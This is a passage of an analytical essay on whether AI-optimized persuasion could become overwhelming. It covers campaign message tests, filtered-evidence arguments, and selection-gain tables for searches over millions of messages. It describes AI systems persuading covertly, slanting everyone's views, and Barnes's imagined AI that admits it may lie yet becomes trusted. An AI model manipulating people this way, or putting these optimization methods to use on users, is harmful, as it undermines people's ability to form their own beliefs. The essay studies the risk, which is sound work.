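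In both countries, people found contact by a chatbot less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also trusted the organization behind it less and were more inclined to avoid future contact. Openly persuasive contact had the same drawbacks compared with informative contact. But using a chatbot didn't clearly reduce people's stated willingness to take part, so a campaign might lose goodwill and still have nearly as many conversations. These answers were about an imagined conversation, and the 0.9% response to the Meta ad suggests they are at best a rough guide to what people would do.

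Political consultants seem to use AI mostly for internal work. *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (AAPC, 2026), a March survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants, found that 57% used AI for work every day, up from 34% a year earlier. They valued it most for tasks such as drafting proposals and summarizing research. The survey listed eight uses, and talking to voters was not among them. 80% thought it ethical to use machine learning to test and optimize digital ads, so many campaigns may use AI to choose messages before they use it to talk to voters.

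Higher Ground Labs describes a few more ambitious projects, including a phone system that two engineers built for a California congressional campaign. It says the system placed 1.5 million calls at about a quarter of the usual cost per call. The group funds this kind of technology and was presenting its successes, so the claim is not independent. If it is true, the same money would pay for about four times as many calls, a much larger gain than the 20% a campaign might get from a better message. But the extra calls help only if they persuade people, and the group does not report whether they affected votes.

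## Whether small measured gains are reassuring about highly optimized arguments

Most of the gains measured so far are modest. A typical test might make an election ad 20% better, and an average ad changes very few votes. These small gains offer only limited reassurance about arguments that a person or a machine picked from a great many because they persuade people. The studies mostly tested a handful of messages at a time, and part of the fear has little to do with how strong the arguments are.

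### An argument written backwards

In *The Bottom Line* (2007), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp make a box more or less likely to hold it. The boxes' owners bid to hire a clever arguer, and box B's owner pays more. The arguer writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with every sign that favors box B and leaves out the rest. Yudkowsky argues that the conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more, whatever the arguer writes above it.

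Every sign on the page may be true. Yudkowsky's follow-up, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, uses a coin that is equally likely to favor heads or tails, by two to one. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. He says the probability that the coin favors heads could then be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose what to report. These are the answers for three possible speakers:

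| What the speaker did | Probability that the coin favors heads |
|---|---|
| Chose three flips before seeing any results | 89% |
| Looked for three heads to report | 59% |
| Reported every head there was | 6% |

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes how this feels to a reader in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young, Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other crackpots, who were almost as convincing and whose theories couldn't all be true. He reasons that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, then sounding convincing is no evidence that an argument is true, and he should trust the professors.

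Barnes applied the worry to AI in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She argued that persuasion suits machine learning because developers can cheaply ask people whether a short conversation changed their minds. She imagined an AI that warns people it may be lying and still has about an even chance of becoming their most trusted source for the next few days. She estimated a 15% chance that someone could build one with $100 million at least a year before AI can plan strategically over long periods, though she called such numbers "very made-up".

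In October 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general ...", according to the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he warned that a model might subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it, if the whole world talks to it and it keeps learning from those conversations.

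In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026), who writes for the research organization Forethought, judges that current AI is more persuasive than professionals in lab tests, though less persuasive than the very best humans. In the real world, Linch places it below professionals. Linch expects AI to surpass the best humans soon, though perhaps not before it fully automates AI research.

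### Why sceptics are less worried

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that people are stubborn rather than gullible. It draws on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who wrote *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), for the claim that most mass persuasion fails when it goes against people's incentives, preferences or values. It also cites a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that they were good at spotting false news but too skeptical of true news.

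Simon and Altay argue that people change their minds mostly for good reasons. For example, people accepted at once that Queen Elizabeth II had died because they trusted the journalists who reported it. Most people also drop a wrong answer to a logic problem when someone clearly demonstrates the right one. But Simon and Altay concede that language models can cherry-pick facts to defend dubious positions.

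The sceptics have since conceded more about AI's persuasiveness. Brewminate quotes Altay as saying that the effects in the large chatbot experiments are much bigger than those of classic campaigns and closer to those of experts talking with people one on one. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and writes that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI beats expert humans in studies but finds no evidence of it working outside them, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can now use it.

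Such evidence would be hard to detect unless the effects were large, since even a trial with millions of voters could miss a 20% improvement in an ad. Limits on attention also don't protect someone who is already paying attention to a long argument. If the question is new to them, they may have no firm view to change.

### The reassuring inference

The case for taking comfort from message tests can be put in three steps:

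1. People with money and skill have searched hard for more persuasive messages.
2. Their searches gained little.
3. So a much larger search, such as one run by AI, would also gain little.

Very little campaign spending goes to searching for better messages. Simon and Altay report that the 2024 US election cycle cost more than $15 billion. Swayable's 146 experiments had about half a million respondents, who would cost about $1.25 million at $2.50 each, or less than 0.01% of that total. Each experiment tested only about four ads. Upworthy usually tried four or five headlines per article, and the Walmart study tried 22 reminders.

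A sceptic could answer that cultures have searched for persuasive arguments for centuries, through sermons, slogans and sales pitches, but it is much less clear that this search produced only small gains. Barnes describes ideologies as competitors that succeed partly by spreading aggressively, and the most successful religions have billions of followers. Families, institutions and armies helped those religions spread, so their success is weak evidence of how strong an argument can get.

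The second step is true of votes, since an ad that moves 0.24% of voters instead of 0.20% is only a small improvement. It is less true of chatbots, where the best combinations of model and prompt were 69% more persuasive than average. Barnes also mentions MKUltra, the CIA's secret mind-control research program, as an attempt at extreme manipulation that achieved little, though she doubts that the CIA ran it well.

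### A million candidates

The third step is the weakest, because it extrapolates from about five messages to perhaps a million. If effects follow a bell curve, E(k) in the formula from the Senate campaign example rises from 1.16 to about 4.9, so the selection gain rises from 20% to 85%. Testing would then replace an ad that moves people by 0.2 points in actual use with one that moves them by 0.37. Even if the test were perfect and its results carried over fully to the field, the winning ad would move them by only 0.7 points.

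The 85% figure also assumes that every candidate gets 2,400 viewers, which would take 2.4 billion respondents. Barnes calculates that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations. The last column of the table instead divides 30 million responses among the candidates, keeping relative spread and the survey–field correlation at 0.5.

| Candidates | Gain with 2,400 people each | Gain with 30 million people in all |
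|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 29% |
| 100 | 44% | 62% |
| 2,000 | 60% | 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 85% | 13% |

Testing a million candidates leaves only 30 people for each, and the search does worse than an ordinary test of five ads. The best single-round plan is to test about 2,000 candidates on 15,000 people each. Dropping weak candidates after a small first round would do somewhat better. Either way, $100 million buys a message less than twice as persuasive as the average one.

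This holds only for a bell curve. The next table compares a bell curve with a fat-tailed distribution that has the same average and relative spread (0.35). The fat-tailed distribution has a tail exponent α of 4, roughly what Azevedo and colleagues estimated for long-run engagement with Bing. Each number is the ratio of the best message's persuasive effect to the average message's, if the tester knows every true effect.

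| Candidates | Bell curve | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 29 |

A campaign that tests five ads at a time would gain the same 40% in both cases and could not tell which one it was in. Small gains from small searches are therefore very weak evidence about large searches. If an average ad is worth 0.2 points and the advantage carried over fully to the field, the best of a million ads would be worth nearly six points, enough to decide most close elections.

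Sceptics can still doubt that persuasion has such a tail. Barnes herself argues that our ancestors gained both from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so evolution probably left few easy tricks to find. The tail must also end somewhere, since a message can't win over more people than currently disagree with it. These arguments are reasonable but theoretical, and the small gains in message tests add almost no support for them.

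### Simulated audiences

Respondents are the main cost of a large search, so a language model that could predict their answers would make it far cheaper. The correlation between the model's predictions and the true effects replaces test reliability in the selection-gain formula. This correlation needn't fall as the number of candidate messages grows, as reliability does with a fixed pool of respondents.

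Most evidence on how well models predict such results concerns clicks. The implied correlation was at most about 0.64 for Claude Opus 5.5 on headlines and about 0.22 for the reward model behind Meta's AdLlama on ad texts. The closest evidence on opinions comes from the British experiments, where a reward model that chose chatbot replies helped open models much more than commercial ones.

Suppose predictions of persuasive effects were as good as these predictions of clicks. A campaign could use the model to pick one winner from a million candidate messages, or to pick 20 finalists and then test each on 2,400 people.

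| Correlation of predictions with true effects | Gain from the model's top pick | Gain from testing 20 finalists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 27% | 55% |
| 0.64 | 78% | 92% |

Testing the finalists would cost about $36,000 at 75 cents per respondent. With the better predictor, this test beats the best single-round test that Barnes's $100 million could buy. So simulated audiences could remove nearly all the cost of a large search if they predict opinions as well as Opus 5.5 predicts clicks.

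Predicted scores may not track persuasion at the extremes. Picking the highest-scoring of a million messages tends to pick ones the predictor overrates, like the repetitive ad text that AdLlama's reward model scored highly. Testing the top-scoring messages on people would catch many of these mistakes, but it wouldn't catch messages that work in surveys and fail in the field.

### How ads differ from the feared case

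A book like Velikovsky's gives a writer more parts to select than a 30-second ad does. Suppose an argument has 20 steps whose effects add up, and the effect of each step varies between versions with a standard deviation of half its average. Choosing the best of five complete texts makes the argument only 13% more persuasive, because strong and weak steps largely cancel out within each text, while choosing the best of five versions of every step makes it 58% more persuasive. Testing every version of every step takes 100 tests, but it selects from about 95 trillion possible texts. Real arguments are less modular, since a persuasive step may contradict the next one.

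The sceptics' evidence also comes largely from elections, in which most people already know whom they support. Barnes notes that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. People are easier to persuade on ballot measures and on policies such as universal basic income, and they should be easier still to persuade about ancient history or a new policy that nobody has debated yet. Results from presidential elections probably understate what an optimized argument could do on these topics.

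Engaged readers may not bother to look for flaws in an AI's argument, though having time to do so might otherwise make them harder to fool than distracted readers. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many believed that an AI can't really change its mind, so they saw little point in arguing with it. People have little at stake in these questions, and they might argue harder about something they care about.

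Even an engaged reader's new opinion may not last. In the study of elite debaters, most of the AI's effect had disappeared within five to ten months. Barnes expects a persuader to counter this by bringing people back before the effect wears off. She compares an AI companion to an opinionated spouse, who has years of conversations to be persuasive. The eight-week test of a covert assistant found no sign of effects building up, but that assistant rarely mentioned its subject.

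Finally, training can keep producing better messages, whereas a test of finished messages only picks the best of them. Suppose a developer tests five messages, writes five variations on the winner, and repeats this for ten rounds. If every round gains as much as the first, the total gain is about 200%, compared with 39% for testing 50 unrelated messages at once. Later rounds would probably gain less as the good ideas ran out.

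The measured gains from training ad writers and chatbots are far below 200%. But the reward model in the British experiments was trained on only 56,283 conversations. Barnes's $100 million would buy about 500 times as many, and nobody has published a result from training on that scale.

### Convincing without being true

Yudkowsky and Alexander claim that optimization weakens the link between an argument being convincing and being true. This is a separate question from whether optimization makes arguments overwhelming, because the link can weaken even if no argument becomes more powerful.

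Suppose a reader thinks a claim about ancient history is as likely to be true as false. A single honest attempt to argue for it has an 80% chance of containing no flaw the reader can find if the claim is true, and a 50% chance if it is false. A reader who finds no flaw should raise their belief from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%.

Now suppose the writer drafts several independent arguments, tries them on similar readers, and publishes one that seems flawless if there is one.

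| Drafts | Seemingly flawless argument exists, true claim | Same, false claim | What the reader should believe after seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| 2 | 96% | 75% | 56% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 97% | 51% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 99.9% | 50% |

After a writer has tried five drafts, a seemingly flawless argument is almost no evidence that the claim is true. A reader who doesn't know about the other drafts will still raise their confidence in the claim to 62%. No argument here moves anyone by more than 12 points, however many drafts the writer tries, so a message test would not find any argument overwhelmingly persuasive. But with five drafts, the reader will find a seemingly flawless case for nearly every false claim, instead of half of them.

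dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, objects that for many false claims, a clever arguer with ordinary resources can't make a convincing case at all. This matters a lot to the result. Suppose that 30% of false claims are indefensible, and that each draft for the others has a 71% chance of seeming flawless, which keeps the overall chance at 50%. The reader should then believe the claim at 59% after seeing a seemingly flawless argument, even if the writer made a thousand drafts. Most of the argument's value as evidence survives.

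The share of false claims that are indefensible depends on the subject and on who is checking. In mathematics it can be nearly all of them, and a commenter on *The Bottom Line* notes that a clever arguer can't fake a machine-verifiable proof. Alexander's experience suggests that very few false claims about ancient history are indefensible when the reader has no training.

Research on chatbots supports both sides. Simon and Altay cite an experiment in which a chatbot greatly reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in true ones, such as MKUltra. That suggests the truth is easier to defend, though nobody had searched for the arguments that best undermine true beliefs. But in the study of debaters, participants couldn't tell a partner's false claims from accurate ones.

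Removing false claims wouldn't restore the link, because someone can report only the coin flips that land heads without ever lying. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) cites the selective use of facts as one reason there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion.

If readers protect themselves by discounting arguments that someone chose for their effect, measured persuasion will be small. The weak effects of political ads may therefore be partly due to voters having learned how one-sided ads are. Small effects are compatible with an argument's persuasiveness still being a sign that it is true, and also with persuasiveness being such a poor sign of truth that people have stopped listening.

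Discounting optimized arguments also blocks true ones. Alexander considers the habit a useful safety valve, but adds that only people who lack it can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. Yudkowsky warns that "that argument was filtered" can become an excuse for ignoring anything unwelcome. Someone who already knows the subject well has less reason to raise that objection, since they probably know their own side's best arguments. He thinks people hearing an argument for the first time, and from only one side, are the ones who should beware.

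The sceptics' best reply is that someone argues the other side in most public debates. In Yudkowsky's example, if one speaker reports every head and a rival reports every tail, the listener knows the results of all ten coin flips and can ignore both speakers' conclusions. Courts and elections rely on this kind of opposition. AI can also search for the best rebuttals, so optimization needn't favor the side that is wrong.

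That protection is weaker in a private conversation with an assistant, where no rival is listening. It is weakest in the case that worries Altman, in which one model gives everybody the same slant and no one has noticed anything to rebut. The economist Tyler Cowen, who was interviewing him, said that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. "I hope you're right," Altman replied. A user could ask a second model for the other side, but if both companies train their models on what users find convincing, the two models may share a slant.
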